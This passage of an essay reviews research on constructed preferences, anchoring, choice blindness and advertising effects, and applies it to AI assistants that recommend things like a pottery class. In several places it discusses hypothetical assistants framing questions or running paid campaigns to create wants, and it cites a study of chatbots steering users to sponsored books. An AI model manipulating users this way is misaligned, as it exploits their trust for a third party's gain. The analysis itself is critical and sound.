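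Students might not know what wine costs in a shop, and some may have treated the number as a hint. The same researchers therefore tested an experience that has no market price and that people could sample in full. They played 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones to 132 people, mostly students. They asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked another whether they would do so for 50 cents, and did not ask a third group. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, in nine rounds with real payments and real noise. The 50-cent group wanted 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group 40 cents and the third group 44 cents. All three groups wanted more for longer noises, but the differences between them did not shrink over the nine rounds.

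In a later experiment, 53 students bid against each other in small groups for the chance to earn money by listening to sounds. Bids became more alike within each group but not between groups, and each group settled near the number it had first considered. Groups that had first considered 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents a sound, and groups that had first considered a dollar earned 59 cents.

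The anchors had a narrower effect than these prices suggest. In another version, 90 students finished by ranking the noise among ten other annoyances. On average it came second, just behind missing a bus by a few seconds and just ahead of buying spoiled milk. The anchor had raised the students' prices by more than half, from $3.55 to $5.76, but had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise. They could tell how bad it was compared with other nuisances, but the anchor changed how they converted that judgment into money.

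### Would you pay to hear the professor read?

Everyone in those experiments agreed that the noise was unpleasant and the keyboard was worth having, but it isn't clear whether the user would like pottery at all. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) studied a much closer case. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom has to whitewash a fence and presents the chore as such a privilege that his friends pay to take a turn.

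At the end of a marketing class at Berkeley, 146 students heard that their professor, Ariely, would give a 15-minute reading from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* the following week. About half were asked whether, hypothetically, they would pay $2 to attend, and the others whether they would attend if they were paid $2. In the first group, 3 per cent said they would pay, and in the second, 59 per cent said they would come for the money. All the students then learned that the reading was free and that they could ask for an email with the time and place. Of those first asked about paying, 35 per cent said they would like to come, compared with 8 per cent of those first asked about being paid.

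A second experiment, with 164 students at MIT, tested whether a first question of this kind also affects the prices people set afterwards. Students were first asked about either paying or receiving $10 for ten minutes of poetry, and then priced readings of one, three and six minutes. On average, those who had considered paying offered money, and those who had considered being paid demanded it. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings. The researchers then gave each group the opposite question, this time about taking part in a study of decision-making. Students who had been willing to pay for poetry wanted money for the study, and the others were willing to pay, so the results can't be explained by one group being more generous.

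A student might reasonably take the first question as a clue to value, because something you are asked to pay for is probably worth something, and something you are offered money to sit through probably isn't. The third experiment tried to remove that clue. Ariely read the opening of a poem aloud for about a minute so that the 81 students knew what they would be getting. Both questions appeared on the same sheet, and the students could see that the last digit of their social security number decided which one they answered. Students with an odd digit answered the question about being paid, those with an even digit answered the one about paying, and the digit was also the number of dollars. Afterwards, everyone said whether they would attend at each of 21 prices, from receiving $10 to paying $10.

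| | First considered paying | First considered being paid |
|---|---|---|
| Would attend free, first experiment | 35% | 8% |
| Would attend free, third experiment | 49% | 9% |
| Average value of the reading, third experiment | −$1.13 | −$4.46 |

The difference was even larger than before, although nobody could have learned anything about the poetry from whether a digit was odd or even. Once the researchers allowed for which question a student had answered, the size of the digit had no effect. Someone who had considered paying $8 valued the reading about the same as someone who had considered paying $2. Students' valuations depended on whether they had thought of the reading as something to pay for or something to be paid to endure.

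Because students were assigned one of the two questions at random, we can calculate the minimum share whose answer depended on which one they got. In the first experiment, 35% accepted the free reading after one question and 8% after the other, so at least 27% would have accepted after the first question but declined after the second. In the third experiment, the figure is at least 40%. But at least 57% of the Berkeley students would have declined either way, so most of them had a view that the question couldn't shift.

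The result also has limits. These students said they would attend, or asked for an email, but the paper doesn't report who turned up. The average value of the reading was negative in both groups, so thinking about paying made many students less reluctant but didn't make the class as a whole keen. The answers may also have differed because a free reading looks like a bargain to someone who has just thought about paying $2, and like a pay cut to someone who has just thought about earning $2. If so, the students' feelings about poetry might not have changed at all, only what they compared the offer with, though they would still give a different answer to an assistant that asked.

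In the free pottery case, the assistant could ask "Would you pay $15 for a trial pottery class?" and then tell the user that it's free. It could also begin with "Would you go to a trial pottery class if the studio gave you $15?" Neither question contains a false statement or pressures her, so both seem to allow a fair encounter. If she resembles the 27 in a hundred, she would accept the class after the first question and decline it after the second. She would then have an unformed want for the class on the lax reading of "would want it after a fair encounter", but not on the strict one. Knowing more about her tastes wouldn't settle whether she has the want, since her answer depends on which question comes first. An assistant trained to get acceptances would learn to ask the first one.

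### How well the results have held up

These early experiments were small. The product experiment had 55 students, so each fifth contained 11 people. In 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted another paper Ariely had co-authored, about honesty on insurance forms, after the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated data for one of its experiments (*Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty*, 2021). Ariely denied fabricating the data. The retraction did not concern the work on anchors or poetry, but both it and the small samples make independent replications more valuable.

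Those replications disagree. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the product experiment in 2012 and found no effect on any of six products. In 2014, another team failed to repeat the result with the unpleasant noise. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) tested whether details that had differed between studies could explain the disagreement, such as whether the anchor came from a social security number or a deck of numbered cards, and whether students took part in a classroom or a laboratory. These details made little difference, and the effect appeared throughout, though it was smaller than in 2003. In the paper's first study, students whose numbers were in the highest fifth would pay 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as those in the lowest fifth, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 times in the original experiment.

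In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) found no clear anchoring effect in a much larger sample. Each of 316 people in Amsterdam received a bottle of wine and rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell the wine at that price and then stated the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls wanted at least €6.07 on average and people with low rolls €5.79, a difference of 5 per cent that could easily be due to chance. In the original experiment, the comparable differences ranged from 57 to 107 per cent.

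*Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, pooled the results of 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price people stated, so the anchor accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in prices. The average correlation was 0.21 for random anchors and 0.42 for anchors that had some bearing on the product. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. The correlations in the 2003 product experiment ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, all above the overall average.

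Ioannidis and colleagues pooled 19 studies and concluded that random anchors have no effect. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams define "random". Li and colleagues included social security numbers, which Ioannidis and colleagues set aside as questionable because many people in an earlier experiment had believed their number was informative. Ioannidis and colleagues also set aside the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, whose instructions did not rule out a link between the card and the real price. That left very few studies with a clearly random anchor, and only one of their results, from about 100 people, concerned an unfamiliar good. In the other studies, anchors affected unfamiliar goods more than familiar ones.

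A much broader meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, supports part of this. It covers 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds, including estimates of facts, and finds a large average effect. The effect was smaller or absent when the numbers were random. It was also weaker when people had a financial incentive, but Li and colleagues did not find this for prices.

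So the claim that any number can set what people will pay now looks too strong. A number that seems informative can still change how they value things, especially unfamiliar ones. Ioannidis and colleagues think that people too readily treat such numbers as information, and that it may be a mistake to call this a distortion of their preferences. This is not very reassuring about assistants, because a user who sees a price or a question from a program that has read her email has good reason to suppose that it was chosen with her in mind rather than at random.

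None of these replications repeats the poetry experiments. The null results with random prices don't settle the matter either, because in the poetry experiments the form of the question made a difference and the amount of money didn't. One team ran all three poetry experiments, with consistent results, and none of these studies tests the finding independently. It is best treated as a demonstration that whether a preference is positive or negative can depend on a question, not as evidence of how often that happens.

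### What choosing does to a preference

People may also come to like a thing more because they have chosen it. The psychologist Jack Brehm ran the first version of the standard experiment in 1956. A person rates a set of things, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. Usually she rates the chosen thing higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades, psychologists took this as proof that choosing changes preferences.

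M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the same pattern can appear when people's preferences haven't changed. Suppose a woman's real liking for two paintings is 7 and 6 out of 10, but her ratings vary, and at first she gives both 6.5. She chooses the first because she likes it better, then rates them again at 7 and 6. Her ratings have spread apart even though her liking for each painting stayed the same, and her choice only revealed which one she already preferred. Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate the paintings twice before choosing. Their ratings also spread apart in the direction of the choice, which couldn't have caused the change because it came afterward.

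Researchers have since designed experiments that avoid the problem, for example by letting chance decide what a person believes she has chosen. Enisman and colleagues, in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), pooled 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and still found that choosing changed preferences by a small to moderate amount. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Georg Granić found no such effect in *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2023), a large experiment in which people chose between lotteries for real money. The two results may be compatible, because people have less to make up their minds about when they choose between lotteries with known prizes and odds than when they choose between paintings or holidays.

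In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced a procedure that separates choice from preference. A person looks at photographs of two faces and points to the one they find more attractive. The experimenter hands them the photograph and asks for their reasons. Sometimes the experimenter uses a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Most people don't notice and go on to explain why they prefer a face they have just turned down. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

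Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether the trick affects later choices. Forty people chose between 15 pairs of faces, and three times the experimenters gave each person the face they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen. The participants caught 11 per cent of the switches at once and another 9 per cent when they saw the face they had chosen. They reported a further 13 per cent only at the end, when asked whether anything had seemed strange. They then chose again from the same pairs, with no tricks. They picked the same face 93 per cent of the time when there had been no switch, and 57 per cent when there had been one. When they had missed the switch, they stuck with their original choice only 44 per cent of the time, so they more often chose the face they had first rejected. These faces also received higher ratings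 at the end, when people judged every face separately.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tried the trick with political opinions, which people might be expected to know and which may matter more to them than faces in a laboratory. On a tablet, 140 people marked how far they agreed with 12 statements about Swedish politics, such as a proposal to return primary schools to state control. Each person then went over four of their answers with the experimenter, after the program had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. People could press a button to correct any answer. They corrected about half of the reversed answers and accepted the rest as their own.

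A few minutes later, they answered the same questions on paper. Where they had accepted a reversal, 73 per cent of their answers were on the side to which the program had moved them. After a week, 41 per cent still were. By then, about 12 per cent of the answers that the program had not altered had also changed sides. The shift towards the false answer was larger among people who also had to explain it, at least in the test a few minutes later. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

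Those percentages exaggerate the effect somewhat, because people tended to accept a reversal when they were less confident to begin with. A fairer measure counts all the reversed answers, including those that people corrected. About 26 per cent of these had changed sides after a week, against 12 per cent of the untouched ones. On the 100-point scale, the average shift was about 13 points at first and 5 points a week later. So the trick had a modest lasting effect even on political opinions, though much of the initial shift faded.

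A woman who has never thought about pottery has no earlier answer to defend, which might make her easier to influence in this way. Suppose her assistant wrongly concludes that she likes crafts and writes, "Since you enjoy making things, here is a pottery class." She may correct it. If she doesn't, and tells a friend that she has always liked working with her hands, the assistant's mistake could become partly true. Anyone who later checked the assistant's profile of her would then find it accurate.

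### When a question changes what people do

These experiments used an anchor or a trick, but an ordinary question can also have an effect. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (1993), Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein studied households surveyed about buying cars and personal computers. Asking households about their intentions once made them more likely to buy. But asking repeatedly made people who had little intention of buying less likely to do so. Both effects were weaker for people who had experience with the product.

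Later work found the same tendency with other behaviours. A 2016 meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues, *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, put the average effect at about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small. Another 2016 meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question–Behavior Effect* by Spangenberg and colleagues, also found that asking people about a behaviour changes how many of them go on to do it. There are several explanations, including that a question can bring to mind an attitude somebody already holds, or that it can make her uncomfortable about failing to do what she has just predicted. If the first explanation is right, a question about pottery should have less effect on someone who has no attitude towards it.

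These experiments complicate the advice that an assistant should ask before acting. A user who says yes to a pottery class may do so partly because she was asked. If the assistant asks every week and she keeps saying no, her mild indifference could turn into a belief that she isn't a pottery person. Asking is still a smaller intervention than booking the class, but her answer doesn't show what she wanted before she was asked.

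The effect of asking also changes how a company should measure uplift, the increase in sign-ups caused by an offer. Suppose the company surveys everyone about their interest in pottery and then sends an offer to half of them. If the survey alone raises sign-ups from 5 in a hundred to 8, and the survey and offer together raise them to 40, comparing the two halves gives an uplift of 32 points. The survey and offer together add 35 points. To measure that total, the company needs another group that gets neither.

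### The case for preferences that were there already

Itamar Simonson, who had done influential work on how context affects choices, argued in 2008 that researchers had overemphasized the construction of preferences. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, he defends the idea of *inherent preferences*, which are stable dispositions to like or dislike things, including things a person has never tried. Someone may not know whether a medium pillow would suit her, and the label may easily sway her guess. After a few nights she will know, and the answer will depend mostly on her neck and her habits. On this view, experimenters have concentrated on momentary decisions, where small changes in wording matter most, and have paid too little attention to what people like once they have experience.

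An inherent preference for something a person has never encountered is very close to an unformed want. If Simonson is right, a good forecast can describe a real preference even when the user can't report it. The anchoring results don't refute this, because people who can't say what a keyboard is worth to them may still be disposed to enjoy one keyboard and hate another. Simonson's view has trouble explaining cases where people had already experienced the thing, as the MIT students had when they heard a minute of the poetry and the headphone listeners had when they heard the noise many times.

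Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals, proposed a related idea in 1996, the *discovered preference hypothesis*. It holds that people facing an unfamiliar choice act on impulse and make mistakes. With practice, feedback and something at stake, they find out what they want, and their choices become consistent. A newcomer to a sushi restaurant may order whatever the waiter mentions first, but after ten visits she orders what she likes. If so, asking people a single question in a classroom gets their answers at the stage when those answers reveal least about what they want.

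People's choices can become consistent even if they haven't discovered a preference they already had. The sushi eater's tenth order might reflect a taste she always had, or one that grew out of what the waiter happened to mention on her first visit. To tell which, we would have to give similar people different first experiences, let them all gain plenty more, and then compare their preferences. Those preferences should end up much the same if people are discovering what they already liked, but should remain different if the first experience shaped them.

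The noise experiments come close to that test, and their results count against Plott. The listeners had practice and real money at stake, and after nine rounds the groups were as far apart as before. In the auctions, each group settled around its own arbitrary number. But nine rounds of listening to a laboratory noise is little experience compared with ordinary life, and another team had trouble repeating the original effect. In Amsterdam, Ioannidis and colleagues also let people trade their wine with each other. Afterwards, the prices they wanted had moved closer to those of their trading partners. The researchers could not say whether people had learned about the wine's shop price or had simply followed the others. For an activity such as pottery, researchers would have to run the test for months, assign beginners at random to different first classes, and track both how much they enjoyed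 it and whether they came back.

The two sides may also be describing different things. Hardly anyone has to construct a dislike of toothache. Ariely and colleagues accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad, and they chose a poetry reading because it was ambiguous. But they argue that many of the most important decisions are ambiguous too. A holiday can combine quiet hours on the beach with screaming children and worries about money, and people find it hard to say whether it was good overall. An evening class can likewise combine a pleasant teacher with a cold bus ride and clay under the fingernails. A person can have firm feelings about each of these and still need to form a view of the evening as a whole.

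### What a forecast can rely on

Dispositions are the safest things for an assistant to predict. If a user gets headaches in noisy rooms and relaxes when her hands are busy, those facts will probably hold next month, however anyone words an invitation. They give the assistant some reason to think she would enjoy pottery more than karaoke. Rankings like this held up well in the experiments. The anchors tripled what people would pay for a keyboard, but people still valued it above the trackball, and the anchors didn't change where people ranked the noise among other annoyances.

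Even rankings can be unreliable. People can easily rank a good wine above an average one, or a short noise above a long one, because the order is obvious. But preference reversals show that the order of two bets can change with the method of asking. People's rankings may also be consistent partly because they remember their earlier answers and stick to them, like the student who had agreed to pay $25 for the average wine. A ranking is better evidence of the user's tastes if it stays the same when the assistant collects it in different ways and on different days.

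Amounts are much less reliable. If an assistant predicts that the user would pay $25 for a class and then shows her that price, it can't treat her agreement as confirmation, since she may agree only because she saw "$25" first. The same problem arises when it asks how many hours a week she would like to spend on a hobby. In another of the 2003 experiments, people weighed an unpleasant drink against minutes of the noise, with no money involved. Those who had first considered three minutes of noise would put up with about twice as much of it as those who had first considered one minute.

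When an assistant is booking a class for a user, the hardest thing to predict is how appealing a class must be before she would rather go than do nothing. The assistant could rank twenty evening classes exactly as she would, but the ranking wouldn't show whether she would rather attend the top twelve than stay home, or only the top two, or none. In the poetry experiments, the wording of the question changed this threshold. Students asked about paying and students asked about being paid both thought that more poetry should involve more money, but they disagreed about who should pay. Where a user ranks pottery may therefore be a fact about her, but whether she says she wants to go on Thursday depends partly on how the assistant asks.

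## Whether selling creates demand

The experiments on constructed preferences lasted minutes and involved noises, poems and bottles of wine. Sellers have been trying to make people want things for much longer and with far more money. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) puts US advertising spending in 2019 at $256 billion. If outsiders can create wants on purpose, the effect should appear in what people buy.

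A rise in sales can have several causes, though. Suppose a pottery studio advertises and thirty more people enrol. Ten switched from another studio. Fifteen had been looking for a class like this but didn't know there was one nearby. The other five had no interest in pottery until they saw the advertisements. The studio's accounts show thirty new customers, but only those five have come to want a kind of thing they didn't want before, as the user in the pottery case would.

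### Galbraith's argument

In *The Affluent Society* (1958, revised 1998), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith asked why rich countries still treat the production of more goods as urgent. The standard answer is that people want the goods. Galbraith thought this answer fails if production also creates the wants. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The case for producing more rests on the urgency of the wants that the goods satisfy.
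2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it. Above all, the process that satisfies the want must not also have created it.
3. As a society gets richer, that process creates more and more of its wants.
4. So those wants cannot show that producing more is urgent.

Galbraith called this reliance of wants on production the *dependence effect*. It can work passively, as when one family's new car makes the neighbours want one, or actively, through advertising and salesmanship. As evidence, he pointed out that firms budget for creating demand as routinely as for making the product. Nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, so advertisers can persuade only people who are far enough from physical need not to know what they want.

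Galbraith imagines a man whom demons give a passion every morning for silk shirts, kitchenware or chamber pots. Galbraith would applaud the man's efforts to find the goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and his efforts stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

Galbraith cautiously concluded from this that we can no longer assume people are better off when production is higher. He also drew a bolder conclusion, that demand which exists only because it was contrived has no utility apart from the contrivance. In the paid pottery case, the cautious conclusion seems right. The assistant can't justify weeks of pottery videos by pointing to the user's keenness, since the videos may have produced it. Even if they did, it doesn't follow that the class is worthless to her however much she enjoyed it, as the bolder conclusion implies.

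### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek attacked the second premise in 1961, in a short essay reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that people would want few of the amenities of civilised life if nobody provided them. He thought our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want the rest by seeing what others enjoy. But he argued that if this made a want unimportant, all human culture would be unimportant too. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and schools try to give children a taste for literature and employ writers to do it.

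Hayek also denied that a producer can determine what people want. Every producer tries, but each is only one influence among many, and the consumer still chooses between their offers. Even if each consumer were under pressure from a single producer, the example of other people would soon outweigh it. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if producers could deliberately determine consumers' wants.

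The literature example defeats the second premise, since a want can matter a great deal even if a supplier created it. But it doesn't show that demand for novels proves their worth. People who value Jane Austen can point to other evidence, such as readers who know hundreds of other books and still go back to hers. Anyone who has talked a friend into pottery needs similar evidence, because the friend's new enthusiasm isn't enough to show that pottery was worth taking up. So Galbraith's cautious conclusion still holds as a rule about evidence, while Hayek's reply shows that a want isn't worthless just because somebody taught it.

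Hayek's defence of sellers also depends on there being many sellers. A shopper in 1961 saw rival shop windows, rival advertisements and what the neighbours had bought. In the paid pottery case, one program runs the campaign and makes the booking. The user still has friends and other sources of ideas, so the program doesn't determine her wants. But the more of her options reach her through the program, the closer she comes to a situation where Hayek would have accepted Galbraith's point.

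### Three models of advertising

Economists have three main models of how advertising raises sales. Suppose a class costs $20, and a user would pay at most $5 for it before an advertising campaign and up to $30 afterwards. She books the class in all three models, but they differ on whether the campaign benefited her.

In the *persuasive* model, the campaign changed her tastes. Dorothea Braithwaite, who developed an early version in 1928, judged the result by the wants people had before the advertising. By that standard, the user pays $20 for a class worth $5 to her and loses $15. Braithwaite showed that such advertising can leave consumers better off only if it brings the price down, for example because a firm that sells more can produce more cheaply. Here the class would have to cost less than $5 for the user to be better off.

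In the *informative* model, her tastes stay the same and the campaign tells her something she didn't know. She would have valued the class at $30 from the start if she had known the teacher was patient and beginners took home a bowl. She therefore gains $10. George Stigler laid much of the foundation for this model in 1961 by analysing what it costs buyers to find out who sells what and at what price.

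In the 1970s Phillip Nelson argued that advertisements can inform people even when they contain hardly any facts, as many do. Buyers can judge some goods, such as a restaurant meal or a pottery class, only by trying them. Customers are more likely to come back if the quality is high, so a good firm can afford to spend more on winning each first visit. Heavy spending on advertising is therefore an indirect sign of quality. On this reasoning, the studio's fee to the assistant could count in the studio's favour. But a bad studio with very low costs might also be able to afford the fee, and a user who doesn't know about the fee can't conclude anything from it.

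Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy set out a version of the *complementary* model in 1993. Her tastes again stay the same, but the advertisement is itself something she consumes, and it makes the product more valuable to her. They wrote a person's utility as *U*(*A*, *X*, *Y*), where *A* is the advertising for a good, *X* is the amount of the good and *Y* is everything else. The crucial assumption is that ∂²*U*/∂*A*∂*X* is positive, so more advertising increases the benefit she gets from a little more of the good. The potter's videos might give her stories to think about at the wheel, making the class worth $30 to her if she has seen them and $5 if she hasn't. After seeing them, she gains $10 on the class, plus or minus whatever the videos were worth to her.

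In Becker and Murphy's model, people may dislike some advertisements, and broadcasters offer free programmes to compensate viewers for watching them. If people enjoy the advertisements and more advertising wouldn't raise the price, the model implies that a monopolist may advertise too little, because it can't charge for all the pleasure the advertisements give.

The complementary model is hard to test, because nobody can observe a utility function and a suitable one will fit almost any behaviour. It also treats watching advertisements as part of a bargain that people accept, which fits poorly with a user who opens her morning summary to see her appointments and finds a promotion for a potter.

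The assistant's best defence in the free pottery case comes from the informative model, on which it tells the user something she didn't know about herself, that she would love pottery. But the model assumes that she already has complete tastes, even for things she has never tried. The poetry experiments give some reason to doubt that, since changing the opening question changed whether students wanted to attend at all.

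### Latent needs and the Walkman

In a 2004 paper on new products, the marketing researchers John Narver, Stanley Slater and Douglas MacLachlan distinguished *expressed needs*, which customers are aware of, from *latent needs*, which they are not. A firm that responds only to expressed needs will build what its customers ask for, and so will its competitors. The researchers found that businesses that also looked for latent needs had more success with new products. Steve Jobs similarly said in a 1998 interview that "people don't know what they want until you show it to them". The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* treats Apple's later products as examples of the process that Galbraith criticised.

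The standard example is the Sony Walkman, a small cassette player with headphones that went on sale in Japan in July 1979. Sceptics doubted that anyone would buy a tape machine that couldn't record. Akio Morita, Sony's chairman, went ahead anyway, and the first 30,000 sold out within about two months.

The Walkman is a weaker example of a new want than it first appears. Its buyers already loved music and listened to it at home and in their cars, and some carried radios. Sony's co-founder Masaru Ibuka was among those who asked for such a device, because he wanted to hear music on long flights. Customers like Ibuka only had to learn that the machine existed to want it, so theirs was an implied want. The user in the pottery case has no existing liking that the class would serve. Some Walkman owners may later have formed a new want, coming to feel that a bus ride without music was incomplete,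 but they acquired it by using the machine.

Stories like this also leave out the failures. Firms that built products nobody asked for or bought were presumably just as confident that they had found a latent need. If marketers use the term "latent need" only after a product succeeds, it can't explain the success.

### Television advertisements for familiar brands

Shapiro and colleagues measured how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged goods, mostly well established ones such as Diet Coke, between 2010 and 2014. They matched weekly sales in 12,671 American shops with the advertisements that households in each area had seen. Firms advertise more where and when they expect people to buy. To separate the effect of advertising from that expected demand, the researchers relied on the way stations sell airtime. Advertisers buy most of it well in advance, and what remains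 varies from city to city, so one city may see more of a brand's advertisements in a given week for reasons unrelated to demand there.

In their model, an advertisement's effect continues after it airs, keeping 90 per cent of its strength from one week to the next, so about 35 per cent remains after ten weeks. The model gives an elasticity for each brand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales eventually rise when advertising goes up by 1 per cent. The median was 0.014, so doubling a typical brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1 per cent.

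Shapiro and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of advertising from zero for two thirds of the brands. It was clearly positive for 26 per cent and clearly negative for 7 per cent. Earlier reviews of published studies had reported average elasticities above 0.15, perhaps because journals prefer to publish large effects. Without adjustments for shop, season and month, the median elasticity doubled to 0.030, so about half of the apparent effect came from firms advertising to people who were going to buy anyway. Comparing shops on either side of the borders between television markets gave a median of 0.0136, almost the same as the adjusted figure.

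If manufacturers keep 30 per cent of the retail price, only 12 per cent of brands earned back what they spent on this advertising in an average week. These results suggest that firms can go on spending heavily on advertising without creating much demand, whereas Galbraith took the size of their advertising budgets as a sign of how much demand they were creating.

These findings are weaker evidence about new wants. Nearly everyone who might buy Diet Coke has heard of it, and the researchers caution that their results may not apply to new products. The sales figures also cover only single brands, and some of a brand's gains may come from its rivals, so even the small effects found are not necessarily new demand for soft drinks.

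### What eBay learned by switching its advertisements off

Search advertising reaches people who have just typed in what they are looking for. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested its effect at eBay by stopping some of the advertisements. In March 2012, eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches that included its own name, such as "ebay shoes", on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines. It still received 99.5 per cent of the clicks through the free search results.

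The larger test covered searches without the company's name, such as "used gibson les paul". For 60 days, eBay stopped these advertisements in 68 areas that contained about 30 per cent of its American traffic and kept them running elsewhere. The advertisements raised sales by an estimated 0.66 per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so they may have had no effect.

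The company's usual records had greatly overstated the effect of its advertisements, because they credited an advertisement with every purchase a user made within 24 hours of clicking on it. When the advertisements stopped, credited sales fell by more than 72 per cent, but total sales hardly changed. Standard statistical methods gave a return of more than 1,400 per cent on the money spent, while the experiment gave a return of minus 63 per cent. An assistant that counts accepted bookings as evidence of its own usefulness could overestimate it by a similar amount.

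The advertisements increased purchases by people who had never bought on eBay, had not bought anything for over a year, or had bought only once or twice in the past year. They had no detectable effect on people who bought more often. This pattern fits the informative model, because regular customers already know what eBay sells. It fits the persuasive model less well, because persuasion ought to work on at least some regular customers too.

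This evidence about wants covers only the second kind of new customer, the people who learn where to find something. Somebody who searches for a used Gibson Les Paul already wants a guitar and has strong views about which one. A search advertisement can only affect where she buys it. Blake and colleagues suggest that advertisements shown while people are reading about something else may persuade more, and a pottery video in a morning summary is more like those.

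### Prescription drugs and the growth of a whole category

To see whether advertising creates demand for a type of product, researchers have to count sales of the whole category, not just one brand. Prescription drugs are a good test case. American drug companies are allowed to advertise to the public, and their spending on these advertisements rose from $266 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion in 2002, according to *Effects of Direct to Consumer Advertising on Medication Choice*. The paper cites an estimate that such advertising accounted for about 12 per cent of the growth in drug sales between 1999 and 2000.

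Chicago Booth's *What Are the Limits of Big Data?* gives a simple starting point. Imagine that 20 per cent of people take antidepressants and a quarter of those take Prozac, so Prozac reaches 5 per cent of the population. Now suppose that a campaign raises this to 5.5 per cent. It could have happened in either of these ways:

| | Take any antidepressant | Prozac's share of them | Take Prozac | Take a rival |
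|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 20% | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Patients switch brands | 20% | 27.5% | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| The category grows | 22% | 25% | 5.5% | 16.5% |

Prozac's maker sells the same amount in both cases. Its rivals lose patients in one and gain them in the other.

In *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, Shapiro (2018) found that antidepressant advertising mostly increased demand for antidepressants in general. The study compared people on opposite sides of borders between television markets, who are otherwise similar but see different numbers of advertisements. Where people saw more advertisements for one antidepressant, demand for its rivals also rose, and the effect lasted. A viewer still has to visit a doctor, who may prescribe a different drug, and by then the viewer may have forgotten the advertised drug's name.

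In a later paper, *Promoting Wellness*, Shapiro (2022) examined what happened to the extra patients. A 10 per cent increase in antidepressant advertising led to 0.3 per cent more new prescriptions, worth $32 million. Absence from work then fell by an amount worth about $770 million. Shapiro found no effect on how often patients switched drugs, had adverse effects or stopped taking their medicine. The gain is 24 times the value of the prescriptions, so large that it would be good to see another team reproduce it. But the absence of any sign of harm counts against the common worry that these advertisements mainly send the wrong people to the doctor.

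Results for other drugs are more mixed. In *Ask Your Doctor*, Sinkinson and Starc compared places where election campaigns displaced more or fewer drug advertisements from television. When a company ran 10 per cent more advertisements, its revenue rose by 0.76 per cent, and when its rivals did so, its revenue fell by 0.55 per cent. If all of them advertised 10 per cent more, each would gain only about 0.2 per cent. Unadvertised drugs in the same class also gained 0.2 per cent. So companies were taking customers from each other, and the category was also growing a little. In a 2016 summary, Starc and Sinkinson report that the effect came mainly from new customers.

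These are some of the best measurements of category growth, but the extra patients may not have acquired a new kind of want. Someone who has felt wretched for a year wants to feel better, and she learns from an advertisement that her condition has a name and a treatment. Her want for the drug follows from a goal she already had, as with the refund. That would not be true of a healthy person who came to see ordinary sadness as an illness, but a count of prescriptions doesn't distinguish the two cases.

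A drug company's advertising also helps its rivals, so each company has a reason to hold back and let the others pay. Shapiro's simulations suggest that the companies would advertise significantly more if they did it jointly. An assistant that makes the booking itself removes the steps at which a customer might go to a rival. If a studio pays an assistant to interest a user in pottery and book her at that studio, the studio gets nearly all the demand it paid to create. This makes creating a new want through an assistant a better investment than creating one through television advertising was.

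### Recommendations and chatbots

Recommendations can change how much people like something and what they will pay for it. In experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues asked people to rate a television programme or jokes after showing them the score a recommender system had supposedly predicted they would give. The researchers had made some of these scores too high or too low, and people's own ratings moved towards them, an effect known as anchoring.

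In 2018, Adomavicius and colleagues reported similar experiments with digital songs. People would pay more for a song when the system showed a higher predicted rating, even when the researchers had assigned the ratings at random. This still happened when everyone had to listen to a sample before naming a price. A forecast such as "you would love this" can therefore raise how much people value something they have just experienced. In the pottery case, if the assistant tells the user its prediction before the class, her enthusiasm afterwards is weaker evidence that the prediction was right.

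Chatbots can also persuade people to choose particular products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro had about 2,000 people choose an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to count as sponsored. Of the people using the search page, which gave sponsored books better positions, 22 per cent chose one, compared with 61 per cent of those using a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Most people didn't notice the steering, and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference.

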